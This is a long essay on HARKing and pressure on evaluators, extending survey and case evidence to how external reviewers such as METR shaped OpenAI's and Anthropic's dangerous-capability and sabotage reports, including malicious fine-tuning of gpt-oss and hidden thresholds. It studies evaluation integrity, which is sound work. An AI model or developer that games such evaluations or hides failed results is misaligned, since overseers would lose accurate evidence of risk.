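Rubin went further in 2022 and now thinks that results can fairly test even a hypothesis constructed from them, because authors who HARK have to give a rationale for it. In his example, a researcher finds that students who ate an apple every day were in a better mood. She then learns from the literature that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain vitamin C, and presents the result as her prediction. Readers can judge that reasoning without looking at her result, then use the result to adjust their confidence in the hypothesis. Rubin calls this post hoc prediction.

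Kerr had considered a similar argument and rejected it, because people who know a result find it hard to say how probable it seemed beforehand. Rubin replies that this bias may affect the researcher's private opinion, but readers can check the reasons she publishes. Another worry is that some rationale will always be available. "Accommodation is easy," Hitchcock and Sober write in a passage that Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*. Rubin accepts this, but points out that scientists look for the best explanation, not just any explanation, so they should reject a contrived one.

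Rubin illustrates the argument with another sharpshooter, Jane, who also repaints her target. She tells her friends that she is a good shot who can't adjust for wind, and that she knew in advance where the bullet would go. Her friends know that she trained indoors and that there was a strong crosswind, so they can work out whether her story predicts where the bullet hit. But Jane admits which target she aimed at, and deceives her friends only about when she thought of the explanation. A developer that removes the original benchmark from its report also hides the target.

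Kerr lists twelve costs of HARKing but concedes that whether they outweigh the benefits is a complex question. Rubin answers all twelve. He says five are really complaints about bad theorising or bad statistics: chance findings become theories, authors use statistical tests they have not justified, new theories are too narrow, old ones survive because they are too vague, and nobody looks for alternative explanations. Readers can notice these faults without knowing when the authors thought of the hypothesis. He blames two more costs on journals' preference for confirmed predictions: students get too favourable a picture of science, and researchers become less open to surprises.

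Rubin considers other items on the list mistaken. Kerr wrote that HARKed hypotheses cannot fail a test, but whether a hypothesis is falsifiable depends on its content, not on when it was proposed. Kerr also worried that disguising an explanation as a prediction hides its weakness. Rubin answers that authors who do this must give a rationale that readers can assess. On the charge of dishonesty, he argues that authors need not disclose scientifically uninformative facts, and that the timing of a hypothesis may be one. Maher's coin-toss example suggests that timing can be informative when readers have to rely on the forecaster.

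Rubin checked Kerr's slippery-slope argument against survey data from 217 early-career German psychology researchers. HARKing was almost unrelated to six other questionable practices, including faking data, but it was associated with leaving out measures, reporting only the studies that "worked", and excluding data after seeing how this changed the result. Rubin says all three can be acceptable in some circumstances. They are still a concern in a safety report, where leaving out results is the main danger.

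The remaining problem is that readers never learn what failed. Rubin accepts that this can bias conclusions, but expects reviewers to ask about obvious alternatives and other researchers to reanalyse public data. Both safeguards are weaker for AI safety reports. In passive HARKing the reviewer asked for the change, so they are less likely to question it, and other researchers have less data to reanalyse because developers have good reasons not to publish detailed results about weapons.

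Rubin also suggests that HARKing may improve hypotheses when expert reviewers encourage it, and this could well be true of threat models and benchmarks. Suppose that a model scores above the baseline on the developer's original benchmark, and a reviewer proposes a much better benchmark, on which a dangerous model scores below the baseline 5% of the time and a safe model 95% of the time. The model scores below the baseline on the new benchmark. A reader who sees only this result will put the chance of danger at 0.6%, while a reader who also knows the original result will put it at 4.5%. The reviewer's advice was good, and the new benchmark deserves more weight than the old one, but leaving out the old result makes the chance of danger look almost eight times lower than the evidence warrants.

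## How often do journal reviewers and editors cause HARKing?

Editors sometimes ask in writing for HARKing. In *Our Editors Must Practice Research Integrity*, Spector describes a decision letter that a friend showed him, from a leading journal of management and workplace psychology. The study had not supported its hypotheses, and the editor rejected the paper for contributing too little, then suggested rewriting the introduction with the theory and hypotheses revised to be "more in line with the findings".

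One letter can't show how common such requests are. Most of the figures people quote don't either, because they measure how many authors HARK for any reason, not how many do so because an editor or reviewer asked. Surveys suggest that a little under half of researchers have HARKed at least once, but there is much less evidence about requests.

### How many authors admit to HARKing

Rubin collected six surveys in which researchers reported on their own conduct.

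| Who answered | What the survey asked about | Number of people | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US psychologists | Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 2,155 | 27% |
| Italian psychologists | The same | 277 | 37% |
| Authors in two applied psychology journals | Any change in hypotheses between the end of data collection and publication | 53 | 38% |
| German psychologists | Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 1,138 | 47% |
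| Management researchers | Selecting hypotheses by statistical significance and presenting a post hoc hypothesis as a priori | 749 | 50% |
| Social and personality psychologists in Australia, Europe and the US | Reporting that unexpected findings were expected | 1,166 | 58% |

On average, 43% of respondents said yes, or about 41% if larger surveys count for more. A yes means "at least once", so someone who HARKed one paper in a long career counts as much as someone who HARKs every paper. The share of HARKed papers could therefore be much lower than 43%. But Rubin thinks the surveys probably underestimate the practice, because researchers under-report conduct they consider undesirable.

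Bosco and colleagues asked each of 53 authors about a particular article, which the other surveys did not do, so their figure of 38% is closer to a rate per paper. But they asked only whether a hypothesis had changed, so the 38% who said yes may include authors who told readers about the change.

The highest figure comes from *The state of social and personality science* (2017), a study led by the psychologist Matt Motyl, and it may overstate the problem. Motyl's team also asked how often respondents used various questionable practices and why. Fradera's *Was the "crisis" in social psychology really that bad?* (2017) reports that a yes often meant "rarely" or "once", and that some respondents had misread the question. Independent judges thought that the stated reasons justified the practice in 90% of cases. The 90% figure covers all the practices in the survey, though, and a good reason is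 easier to find for dropping a failed experimental condition than for claiming to have predicted an unexpected result.

Bedeian, Taylor and Miller report an even higher number in *Management Science on the Credibility Bubble* (2010). Of 384 American management academics, 92% said that within the previous year they had "observed or heard about" colleagues developing hypotheses after the results were known. Bedeian and his co-authors acknowledge that several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind. The wording also covers colleagues who disclosed their post hoc hypotheses.

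### How many do it on request

Rubin cites ten works on requests from editors and reviewers, but some of them don't count the requests. In their survey, Bedeian and colleagues asked about 11 kinds of questionable conduct, none of them requests from reviewers. The closest evidence they report is a comment from one respondent, who had seen "a lot of reshaping work to meet reviewers' and editors' expectations". Yet Bosco and colleagues cite only this survey when they write that reviewers often suggest adding hypotheses.

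Motyl's question about HARKing did not mention reviewers either. In *HARKing*, Kerr summarizes his own survey data as showing that at least some forms of the practice are common and that many people consider them inappropriate. His summary covers authors' conduct and people's opinions of it, but not how often reviewers or editors request HARKing.

Bosco and colleagues wrote to researchers about 62 articles published between 2005 and 2010 in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and *Personnel Psychology*, and 53 replied. Twenty said that at least one hypothesis had changed after data collection. Twelve recalled a change that the authors had initiated, and 11 (21% of all respondents) recalled one that resulted from review. At least three must have recalled both, since only 20 reported any change. Review therefore played a part in about half of the articles whose hypotheses changed.

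Fifteen authors said they couldn't remember whether or how their hypotheses had changed. Of the other 38, seven (18%) recalled a change that came from review. This is the most direct estimate in any of these surveys, but it is rough. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 33%.

The figure also doesn't show what the reviewers wanted, or whether the authors told their readers about the changes. Some of the 11 changes could have been proper. Bosco and colleagues revised their own article openly. They added several variables during peer review, had people outside the team code them at the reviewers' request, and said so in the article.

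*Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline* (Bedeian, 2004) reports a survey of 173 lead authors from two leading management journals. Nearly a quarter admitted that, to placate a reviewer or editor, they had made changes they thought were incorrect. Bedeian complains that reviewers sometimes have authors test extra hypotheses, or recast or drop hypotheses that produced null results, and that readers seldom hear about it. The survey figure covers incorrect changes of every kind, however, and one of the two journals publishes theory rather than tests of hypotheses. Still, if nearly a quarter of authors will make a change they believe is wrong, more would presumably accept a new hypothesis that seems reasonable to them.

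### What happens between a dissertation and an article

Researchers can avoid relying on authors' memories by comparing documents. According to Rubin, *Forgetting What We Learned as Graduate Students* (Mazzola and Deuling, 2013) compared 215 published articles with 127 unpublished dissertations in industrial and organisational psychology from 2010 to 2012, and found that the articles had a significantly higher percentage of supported hypotheses. Rubin takes this as evidence of HARKing, but the articles and dissertations reported different studies, so journals might instead have preferred studies whose hypotheses were supported.

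The management researcher Ernest O'Boyle and his colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing 142 dissertations in management and applied psychology with the articles published from them. Retraction Watch's *The Chrysalis Effect* (2014) quotes their main counts. Statistically significant results supported 45% of the 1,978 hypotheses in the dissertations and 66% of the 978 in the articles, so the ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses rose from 0.82 to 1.94. Authors had dropped hypotheses that failed, added ones that succeeded, reversed the direction of some predictions and altered data. According to Bosco and colleagues, dropping was the most common of the three kinds of change to hypotheses and reversing was the least common.

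Kepes, Keener and colleagues (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices Among Researchers in the Most Research-Productive Management Programs*, repeated the exercise with 63 dissertations by academics at ten leading departments. The ratio rose from 0.58 to 1.47, almost the same proportional increase.

In this sample, the whole rise in the success rate came from leaving out failed hypotheses. Authors carried 28% of their supported hypotheses from the dissertation into an article, but only 10% of their unsupported ones. Of the 970 hypotheses in the articles, 619 had no counterpart in the dissertation, and Kepes and colleagues call these "potentially HARKed". But the results supported only 58% of these new hypotheses, compared with 62% of those carried over. Authors who were inventing hypotheses to fit their results would hardly have reported so many failures, so many of the new hypotheses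 were probably real predictions.

Bosco and colleagues looked for traces of HARKing in finished articles instead. They collected 247 correlations between job performance and nine other variables, such as extraversion and self-efficacy. The correlations averaged 0.20 where authors had hypothesised a relation and 0.09 where they had not. Bosco and colleagues tested many other explanations but still call this difference a "presumed" effect of HARKing. Their caution is sensible, because researchers who know their field will tend to hypothesise the stronger relations even without HARKing.

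None of this evidence separates reviewers' influence from other causes. Turning a dissertation into an article can take years, and an author might cut a failed hypothesis to save space, on a co-author's advice, or because she expects reviewers to dislike it. Even a cut made because she expects reviewers to object would be active HARKing, because no reviewer asked for it. O'Boyle and Kepes would have needed the draft that each author first submitted to distinguish such cuts from the ones reviewers requested. A commenter on the Retraction Watch post rightly asked how many of the 142 authors had tried to publish all their hypotheses and had some rejected in review.

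The dissertation is not a perfect starting point either. Students finish writing it after they know the results, and their supervisors and examiners have their own views, so some hypotheses may have changed before the comparison begins.

Kepes and colleagues found more potentially HARKed hypotheses in the most prestigious journals. Reviewers at those journals may demand more changes, but authors also have more to gain from changing their hypotheses unprompted.

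Even a submitted draft can mislead if the paper was previously submitted to another journal. If the author in Spector's story followed the editor's advice and sent the rewritten paper elsewhere, the second journal's files would contain no request to change the hypotheses, and its reviewers might never learn that there had been different ones. This may not be rare, since Bedeian describes editors who reject a paper and then recommend using the reviewers' comments to revise it for another journal.

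### What reviewers ask for

The best evidence on what reviewers actually request comes from medicine. Some medical journals practise open peer review, which lets researchers compare manuscripts before and after review and read the reviewers' requests. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) did this in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, using 93 randomised trial reports published in BioMed Central's medical journals in 2012.

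The reviewers asked for few changes on average, and most of those were improvements, such as clarifying the trial's outcomes or toning down a conclusion to match the results. Some asked for analyses that the researchers had not planned. The reviewers missed more omissions in the reports than they found.

A later study, *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed authors whose trials had recently appeared in 18 high-impact medical journals. Of the 893 authors invited, 258 replied. One question was about the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Its role is similar to that of a hypothesis, because choosing a new one after seeing the results would change what the trial appears to have tested.

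Only eight authors (3%) said an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, and two of the eight described a request for a real change. One journal wanted a single primary outcome where the trial's plan had two. In the other case, a reviewer wanted to replace the average severity of depression during the trial with its severity at the end of treatment. Both authors argued against the request, and it was dropped.

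Requests for additional analyses were far more common. Of the 258 authors, 94 (36%) received one and 83 of them complied, most often to avoid rejection. At least 29 of the requests were for subgroup analyses, which give separate results for groups such as women or older patients. In 72 of the 94 cases, the published article did not indicate that the additional analysis was missing from the trial's plan.

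These 72 cases come close to passive HARKing, but an extra analysis becomes HARKing only if the authors also write that they expected the result. The survey had no question about that.

Reviewers asked 60 authors (23%) to change their overall conclusion, and 53 of those requests were for a more cautious one. Only one author described pressure for a more positive conclusion, for a trial that had not found the expected difference.

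Another team examined how reviewers dealt with spin, reporting that makes results look better than they are. Their sample was 128 medical studies without random assignment, published in BioMed Central journals from 2011 to 2013. Reviewers found spin in 70 manuscripts (55%). They also asked authors to add spin to 19 manuscripts (15%), and the authors added it to 11 of them.

Reviewers objected to spin in more than three times as many manuscripts as they tried to add it to. Authors seem to have followed good and bad advice at fairly similar rates. They completely deleted 82 of the 123 examples of spin that reviewers identified (67%), and added spin to 11 of the 19 manuscripts where reviewers wanted it (58%). The reviewers' main weakness was failing to identify spin in the abstract's conclusions, the part that most people read, which happened in 97 of the 128 reports.

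Authors may also fail to apply good advice beyond the document that prompted it. When reviewers for an American research funder commented on spin in 55 reports, the authors responded to the comments on 47 of them. Of 44 related journal articles to which the same comments could have applied, 27 still contained the spin.

### Why the medical and management figures differ

In Bosco and colleagues' survey, 21% of authors recalled changing a hypothesis because of review. In the medical survey, fewer than 1% described being asked to make a real change to the primary outcome, and none of them made the change. The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Bosco and colleagues asked about a change to any hypothesis, and a management article can contain a dozen. The medical researchers asked only about the primary outcome, which is the one authors are least free to change.

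Registration probably matters too. In the medical survey, 91% of the trial reports gave a registration number, which points to a public record of the trial's design. An author can cite that record when a reviewer suggests a different outcome. Most of the management authors probably had no comparable record to show an editor.

Even registered trials don't always report what they planned. The COMPare project, discussed in the medical survey, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. It found that 354 planned outcomes were missing from the articles and that authors had added 357 new ones without saying so. Those counts include secondary outcomes and, like the dissertation figures, don't show who wanted the changes.

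The medical figures may also be too favourable. Only 29% of the invited authors replied, and those who had given in to a bad request might have been less willing to take part. The survey covered papers that high-impact journals had accepted, so it missed authors who refused a request and whose papers were then rejected. Reviewers at journals with open review may also word their reviews more carefully if they expect outsiders to read them.

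A randomised experiment could give a clearer answer. Journals could hide the results from some reviewers, as registered reports do at the planning stage, and compare what each group asks for. *The present and future of peer review* explains why such trials are difficult. Journals and authors have to agree to take part, those who agree may not be typical, and people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Such trials are still possible. In *Peer reviewed evaluation of registered end points*, researchers introduced a data sheet in stages at 13 medical journals, which showed reviewers each trial's registered primary outcome.

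### The likely rate and direction

For management research without registered plans, a reasonable guess is that review leads to a changed hypothesis in about one in five published articles. The guess rests on 11 people's memories, and the rate of passive HARKing must be lower if some of them told readers about the change or made a proper correction. Successful requests to change the primary outcome of a registered trial look very rare. Undisclosed extra analyses are much more common, occurring in 72 of the 258 trials in the survey (28%).

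Reviewers usually want weaker conclusions, and the evidence for this is fairly good because it comes from review files as well as authors' recollections. But their requests about analyses more often add something unplanned, which authors often don't label as unplanned. These studies don't report how many requests about hypotheses were helpful and how many were harmful. A reviewer could easily make a paper's conclusion more cautious while leaving readers with a worse idea of what the authors originally set out to test.

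## How often do clients press evaluators to change their findings?

Clients who commission an evaluation mostly ask for more favourable conclusions, unlike journal reviewers, who mostly ask for more cautious ones. The best evidence comes from programme evaluation, which judges whether a policy, training scheme or charity project works. A programme evaluator usually works under contract for the body that runs or funds the programme, and shows that body a draft before publication. An external evaluator who tests an AI model under an agreement with its developer is in much the same position.

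In American and Swiss surveys, between 40% and 50% of evaluators said that someone with a stake in the result had pressed them to misrepresent it. Clients ask for changes of any kind much more often, and many of those changes are proper.

### What evaluators report

Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37% replied. Of those who replied, 42% had been pressured to misrepresent findings, and 70% of that group had been pressured more than once. They were usually asked to make the results look more positive, or less negative, than they thought the results were.

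Like the surveys of HARKing, this one counts people and gives no rate per report. Evaluators who had been pressed may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents thought 16% of the episodes ended in misrepresentation, but they were judging their own conduct, so the true share could be higher. In nearly 40% of episodes, they believed the person pressing them knew it was a request to misrepresent. In many of the others, the client may have thought the request reasonable.

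*Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared the American results with surveys from Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, attempts to influence an evaluation came most often from the person who had commissioned it. The requests ranged from changes of wording to outright misinterpretation of the results, according to Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016). Of the German evaluators who had experienced pressure, 49% had faced it in more than one evaluation.

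*Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) describes a Swiss survey in which around half of evaluators reported having experienced pressure, nearly all of them repeatedly. Clients had asked 60% to distort the content of their results, presumably 60% of those under pressure, since only half reported any. Pressure was more common in summative evaluations, which give a verdict on a programme, than in formative ones, which suggest how to improve it.

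The British figures are the most useful because each respondent answered about a single report. LSE GV314 Group and Page (2014), in *Evaluation under contract*, surveyed just over 200 academics who had recently done research for the government. As they were finishing their latest report, government bodies asked 52% of them for substantial changes, meaning changes that affected how readers would interpret or weigh the findings. Of the 89 who described their response, 20% simply made the changes, 74% reached a compromise and 5% refused. Roughly half of all the reports therefore changed to some extent after such a request.

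One respondent described something close to the suppression of a hypothesis. An official had insisted, against the researchers' advice, on a set of figures that he thought would make the programme look better. When the figures came out badly, he wanted them removed from both the summary and the main report. His team emailed or phoned four or five times a day, and the figures were eventually removed from the executive summary.

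Another respondent described a rule of thumb that many evaluators would probably endorse, accepting new wording unless it contradicted the data. This works well against false statements but poorly against passive HARKing, because a hypothesis written to fit the data never contradicts them.

### Do the requests make reports more favourable?

Overall, the British reports that changed were not noticeably more favorable to the government. Among researchers who compromised, 52% produced a final report that supported the policy, compared with 46% of those who had received no request and 15% of those who made every change. None of these differences is statistically significant. LSE GV314 Group and Page interpret this pattern as a sign that researchers resisted. But officials presumably ask for changes mostly when a draft is critical, and a critical report that has been toned down still counts as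 critical. Only comparing drafts with final reports could show whether the requests softened the findings.

The researchers' answers were much more closely related to who had set the research questions. When the researchers set them alone, 23% of reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when the government set them and 57% when the two worked together. The study concludes that governments influence results mainly at the start. That is plausible, though departments might also write more precise questions for programmes that are already going well. Under either explanation, a report can favour its client even if the client never asks for it to be reframed.

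*Policy research under pressure*, a study of Dutch government research, cites the survey as showing that only 17% of respondents faced no pressure at all. The count includes too much contact and requests to change the draft, but it also treats government involvement in the research questions as pressure, even though it is normal for a client to say what it wants to know.

### What clients say they ask for

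Clients are harder to survey. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, emailed more than 55,000 addresses in the United States and got 62 usable respondents, many of whom skipped questions. Of the 27 who answered the relevant questions, 17 had at least once asked an evaluator to rephrase evaluative sentences, eight had asked for certain parts to be omitted, and seven had asked for a more positive presentation.

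In the study, 84% of clients had exerted "destructive" influence at least once. That sounds worse than it is, because the destructive acts include renegotiating the fee and mentioning how other evaluators would have proceeded. Schmidli and colleagues also point out that asking for a more positive presentation can be proper if it removes a factual error.

Clients who had been dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to report destructive influence. Of 18 clients, four had at least once let an evaluator know that dissatisfaction could mean losing future work, and one had threatened not to publish the report.

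None of the 32 American clients who answered the question could recall an evaluator accusing them of pressure, and in an earlier Swiss survey, only one of 39 could. The samples are too small and self-selected to compare directly with Morris and Clark's 42%. But the results suggest that evaluators often deal with pressure without telling the client they see it as pressure.

### Separating a correction from a distortion

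A client often knows the programme better than the evaluator and can spot real mistakes. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be open to criticism and feedback, although a client must not ask them to distort their findings.

Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, sort such requests by whether the influence is constructive or destructive and whether the client exerts it directly or indirectly. Schmidli and colleagues used the examples below in their survey.

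| Form of influence | Direction | How the client exerts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment | Constructive | Directly | Showing the evaluator what to improve, without distorting the results |
| Support | Constructive | Indirectly | A general commitment to making the evaluation as good as possible |
| Distortion | Destructive | Directly | Demanding that the evaluator shorten certain results |
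| Undermining | Destructive | Indirectly | Proposing amendments that delay the evaluation |

The examples show how much depends on circumstances, since shortening a result may be ordinary editing. Pleger and Sager therefore add three criteria, which Schmidli and colleagues put as questions:

- **Awareness:** is the client aware of what they are doing?
- **Intention:** do the consequences lower the quality of the evaluation?
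- **Accordance:** do the consequences violate scientific standards?

The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence, and the answer on Accordance counts most. The questions about awareness and intention are less helpful than their names suggest. A client who corrects a wrong date is also aware of influencing the report, and the question about intention is really about effects.

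Suppose a training programme fails to raise employment but does raise participants' confidence. The client suggests, in good faith, that the evaluator present the study as a test of whether the programme builds confidence, and may even think this improves the report. If the evaluator agrees and doesn't tell readers about the original question, the change still violates scientific standards, so it would count as destructive under the classification scheme. This is consistent with the two-condition test for passive HARKing, which does not depend on intentions either. If the evaluator reports both questions and says when the second arose, the same suggestion could count as betterment.

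### The Dutch justice ministry and its research centre

The WODC, a formally independent research centre inside the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, publishes around 90 reports a year, most of them commissioned from outside researchers. In December 2017 the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that senior officials had interfered in the centre's research on cannabis policy. The programme relied on internal documents and on a whistleblower who had complained in 2014. According to DutchNews.nl's *Justice ministry manipulated studies into cannabis policy, says Nieuwsuur*, researchers had changed unwelcome conclusions and reformulated research questions at officials' request. NL Times' *Dutch officials influence results of independent research* (2017) recounts one of the whistleblower's examples, in which the ministry insisted that a study of regulated cannabis cultivation find it unfeasible.

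The minister set up three inquiries. One found that the whistleblower had acted in good faith and on good grounds. It also found that the centre's head, Frans Leeuw, and the ministry's top civil servant had handled her complaint carelessly, and Leeuw resigned (DutchNews.nl, *Justice ministry research chief quits after report on whistleblower failings*, 2018).

Another inquiry, by Onderzoekscommissie WODC I (2018), examined the three drug studies in the complaint. For a study of coffee shops, where the Dutch authorities tolerate cannabis sales, it looked at officials' involvement in the drafts and at a change made after the supervisory committee had approved the text. It nevertheless concluded that all three studies were honest, careful and reliable, and that their summaries were correct and complete. This conclusion contradicts the simple form of the most serious public accusation, that the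 ministry had manipulated the findings.

The broadest inquiry, Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("Uncomfortable research", 2019), covered the centre's whole relationship with the ministry. It found repeated attempts to influence research, especially on politically sensitive subjects. Researchers usually resisted, but the committee thought improper influence had probably succeeded in at least a few studies. Its examples include adjusting the research question during a study, changing the method, altering a conclusion and delaying publication, all for policy reasons. The committee found no sign that this had happened on a large scale.

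A survey for the inquiry drew answers from 673 people. *Policy research under pressure* reports that 29% of 51 researchers at the centre had experienced unwanted influence from justice officials in the previous two years, and 23% of outside researchers said the same. Only 3% of the centre's researchers admitted changing results for policy reasons, but about 9% of outside researchers said they had seen the centre's researchers alter reports for such reasons. The centre's researchers may have understated their own changes to look better, but several outside researchers could also have witnessed the same incident.

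The survey defined unwanted influence as pressure that leads researchers to change a study's design or outcome against their own conviction. A researcher who came to prefer an official's new question would not have counted the change as unwanted influence, so the figures may miss some of the changes that most resemble passive HARKing.

Officials rarely gave orders, which the centre's rules prohibited. Instead, they suggested revisions for "methodological reasons", marked up the text, or invited junior researchers to meet a senior director. One researcher kept all the findings in a report but moved some into a footnote. Others could not control how their findings were presented after they had finished. The ministry announced in a press release that its approach to serious crime had reduced reoffending, although the researchers had clearly said they found no such link.

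In a letter to parliament, the justice minister also addressed four other studies in which the broad inquiry had found influence (Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2019). The lead researchers all told the centre that the influence had not affected their reports. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and the centre had asked them about scientific quality, not about whether readers knew of any changes.

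The minister accepted the main recommendations. The centre would move out of the ministry's building, gain firmer legal independence and appoint a chief science officer. Officials could comment on research only through the supervisory committee. He also asked the centre to publish more of its starting memos. These set out what each study is meant to investigate, so publishing them would at least let outsiders compare the original question with the final one.

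### When a sponsor can hold back a clinical trial

A client that can block publication has less need to negotiate over wording. *Presidential Address*, published by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, describes a drug trial funded by a pharmaceutical company. Twenty-two people completed the trial, a four-way crossover in which each participant received four treatments in random order. The trial's seven authors published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 1997, after the company withdrew its objections.

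The address calls the case extreme, but says that contracts in client-funded research often restrict publication and that clients may press researchers, often subtly, to change an interpretation. One trial cannot show how common this is in medicine, but it does show why registration would not be enough, since a registered plan does not tell readers what the trial found. A client's power to object can also affect published reports, if researchers accept milder wording to avoid a long dispute.

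### What carries over to AI evaluation

The programme evaluators' experience suggests that the developer is the party most likely to press an AI evaluator, usually for a more reassuring report. Judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold is a summative evaluation, the kind over which evaluators in Switzerland faced more pressure. A developer can also influence the result before testing begins by deciding which version of the model the evaluator sees, how long the evaluator has access to it, and which questions the evaluation should address.

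These percentages can't be applied directly to AI evaluation, because programme evaluators mostly judge policies and services, for many different clients, and none of the surveys asked whether a hypothesis had changed. The British figure of 52% is evidence that clients who see a draft routinely make substantial requests. It can't be used as an estimate of how many AI evaluations contain passive HARKing, because it includes sound corrections and requests that evaluators refused.

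Another difference is that some AI evaluators are unpaid. They have no fee to lose, but they depend on developers for access, and that dependence could be stronger than a financial one. An academic who falls out with one ministry can work for another or return to teaching, whereas an evaluator of the most advanced models has only a few developers to turn to. METR has described how working relationships shaped one of its reports. Unpaid evaluators also have reputations and donors to think about, and some may be tempted to make a result sound more alarming, a temptation about which surveys of client pressure provide little evidence.

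The British academics had some protection that AI evaluators may lack. Their careers depended on a reputation for independence, and the civil servants who managed research sometimes shielded them from colleagues responsible for the policy. A developer's safety researchers might similarly shield evaluators when the communications or legal team wants changes, but these researchers work for the company whose model is being tested. Financial auditors sometimes have legal protection from such pressure.

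A lack of complaints would not be very reassuring either. Programme evaluators rarely confront their clients about pressure, and an AI evaluator who hopes to test the developer's next model has a similar reason to keep quiet.

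## What changed when external reviewers asked AI developers to revise their reports?

External reviewers of AI developers' reports have mostly asked for clearer reasoning or harder tests. The public cases from 2025 and 2026 show no sign that a reviewer persuaded a developer to replace a failed prediction with a successful one. METR's request that Anthropic make testable claims about a model it had already tested came closest to passive HARKing.

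METR was a reviewer in all of these cases, so they show how one organisation works with two companies. The table lists its main requests.

| Report and request | Timing | What readers can find out | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI): train and test the model harder | Before the final tests | OpenAI and METR both say which advice OpenAI took | Better, because a dangerous model was less likely to pass |
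| gpt-oss: justify ProtocolQA and give clear criteria for danger | Before the final tests, and again after publication | OpenAI gave a reason for using ProtocolQA but kept its thresholds private | Slight |
| 2025 pilot report (Anthropic): rethink the threat models | During drafting, probably after the evidence cutoff | Anthropic says that it revised them | Probably better, but hard to check |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (Anthropic): consider other ways training could go wrong | After testing and first publication | METR published reviews of both versions | Better |
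| Opus 4.6 sabotage report: say which abilities sabotage would need | After testing and first publication | METR published reviews of both versions | Clearer, but no new test of the model |
| Automated research section (Anthropic): correct the account of a staff survey | After publication | METR published the old wording and a proposed correction | Better, if Anthropic made the correction |

### Advice before the final gpt-oss tests

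Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, its researchers trained the model further themselves to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. They called this malicious fine-tuning. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent.

The results OpenAI shared at that stage came from another model, o4-mini. METR saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of o4-mini's tests, and asked the researchers questions at a meeting. OpenAI then took some of the advice and ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

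These requests fail the first condition of the test for passive HARKing, because METR made them before anybody had the final results.

Some of the advice made it harder for OpenAI to reach a reassuring conclusion. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, the benchmark about faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI added a set of procedures into which o3, another of its models, had inserted errors. The conclusion that a model falls short of experts has passed a more severe test, in Mayo's sense, if the model was first trained on similar material.

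Another request lowered the scores instead of raising them. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version turned out to have overestimated how well models did. This looks like a proper correction, even though lower scores suit a developer that hopes for low ones, because the fault was in the benchmark and OpenAI reran every model on the new version.

The timing does less to rule out HARKing than it first appears to, because both sides already knew how OpenAI's earlier models had performed. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3, which was close to OpenAI's "High" threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations. Anyone who knew this could guess that a new model of similar ability would fall short only on ProtocolQA. METR responded by asking for more scrutiny of that benchmark, so its advice is less of a concern than how OpenAI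 decided which benchmarks mattered.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed.

### A reason for using ProtocolQA

METR asked OpenAI to explain when it would classify a model as High capability and why ProtocolQA was part of that decision. OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure.

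This reason is sensible, but stating it doesn't show when OpenAI first had it. OpenAI may have chosen ProtocolQA for this purpose and never written the purpose down, or it may have thought of the reason after seeing that ProtocolQA was the one benchmark on which o3 fell short. In the second case, OpenAI would have done something like the TARKing that Weiss and colleagues describe, since the prediction stayed the same and only the reason for it was new.

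Rubin would reply that readers can judge the reason without knowing when it was proposed. They can ask whether error detection is a separate skill and whether an attacker would need it. But the most obvious evidence that it is a separate skill is that o3 did well on the other benchmarks and badly on this one. The low score also kept o3 below the full set of expert baselines, so it can't independently support the choice of benchmark.

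METR notes that o3 also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, a newer benchmark. This gives the ProtocolQA result a little independent support.

Wherever the reason came from, it did not replace a hypothesis. OpenAI already had ProtocolQA in its set of evaluations when METR asked about it, and kept it there even though an external reviewer wanted it dropped from the thresholds.

### Thresholds that outsiders could not see

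OpenAI's answer about its criteria was much less informative. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" covering evaluation results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper on the experiments, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or its preregistration procedure. METR's readers also can't learn how the published paper differed from the draft on this point, because OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to the draft.

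The two answers are compatible. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities treats test scores as indications and leaves the decision to an overall judgement, so the company could fix a threshold in advance and still let its staff override it. But readers would then need to know whether the staff had overridden the threshold.

A preregistration that outsiders can't read may still be useful. If a dated file inside OpenAI lists the expert baselines a model must exceed, it could stop OpenAI's staff from changing them later. The rule-out claim would then be better supported than outsiders can tell. But the file might also be so vague that almost any set of scores would have counted as safe.

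OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it preregistered its criteria or chose them afterwards. Readers who take its word will trust the rule-out claim more than readers who doubt that it preregistered them.

METR asked OpenAI to reveal its criteria rather than change them, so this is not passive HARKing. But OpenAI told METR about the preregistration only after the results were public, so its statement is weak evidence of what it had decided beforehand.

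### The 2025 pilot report

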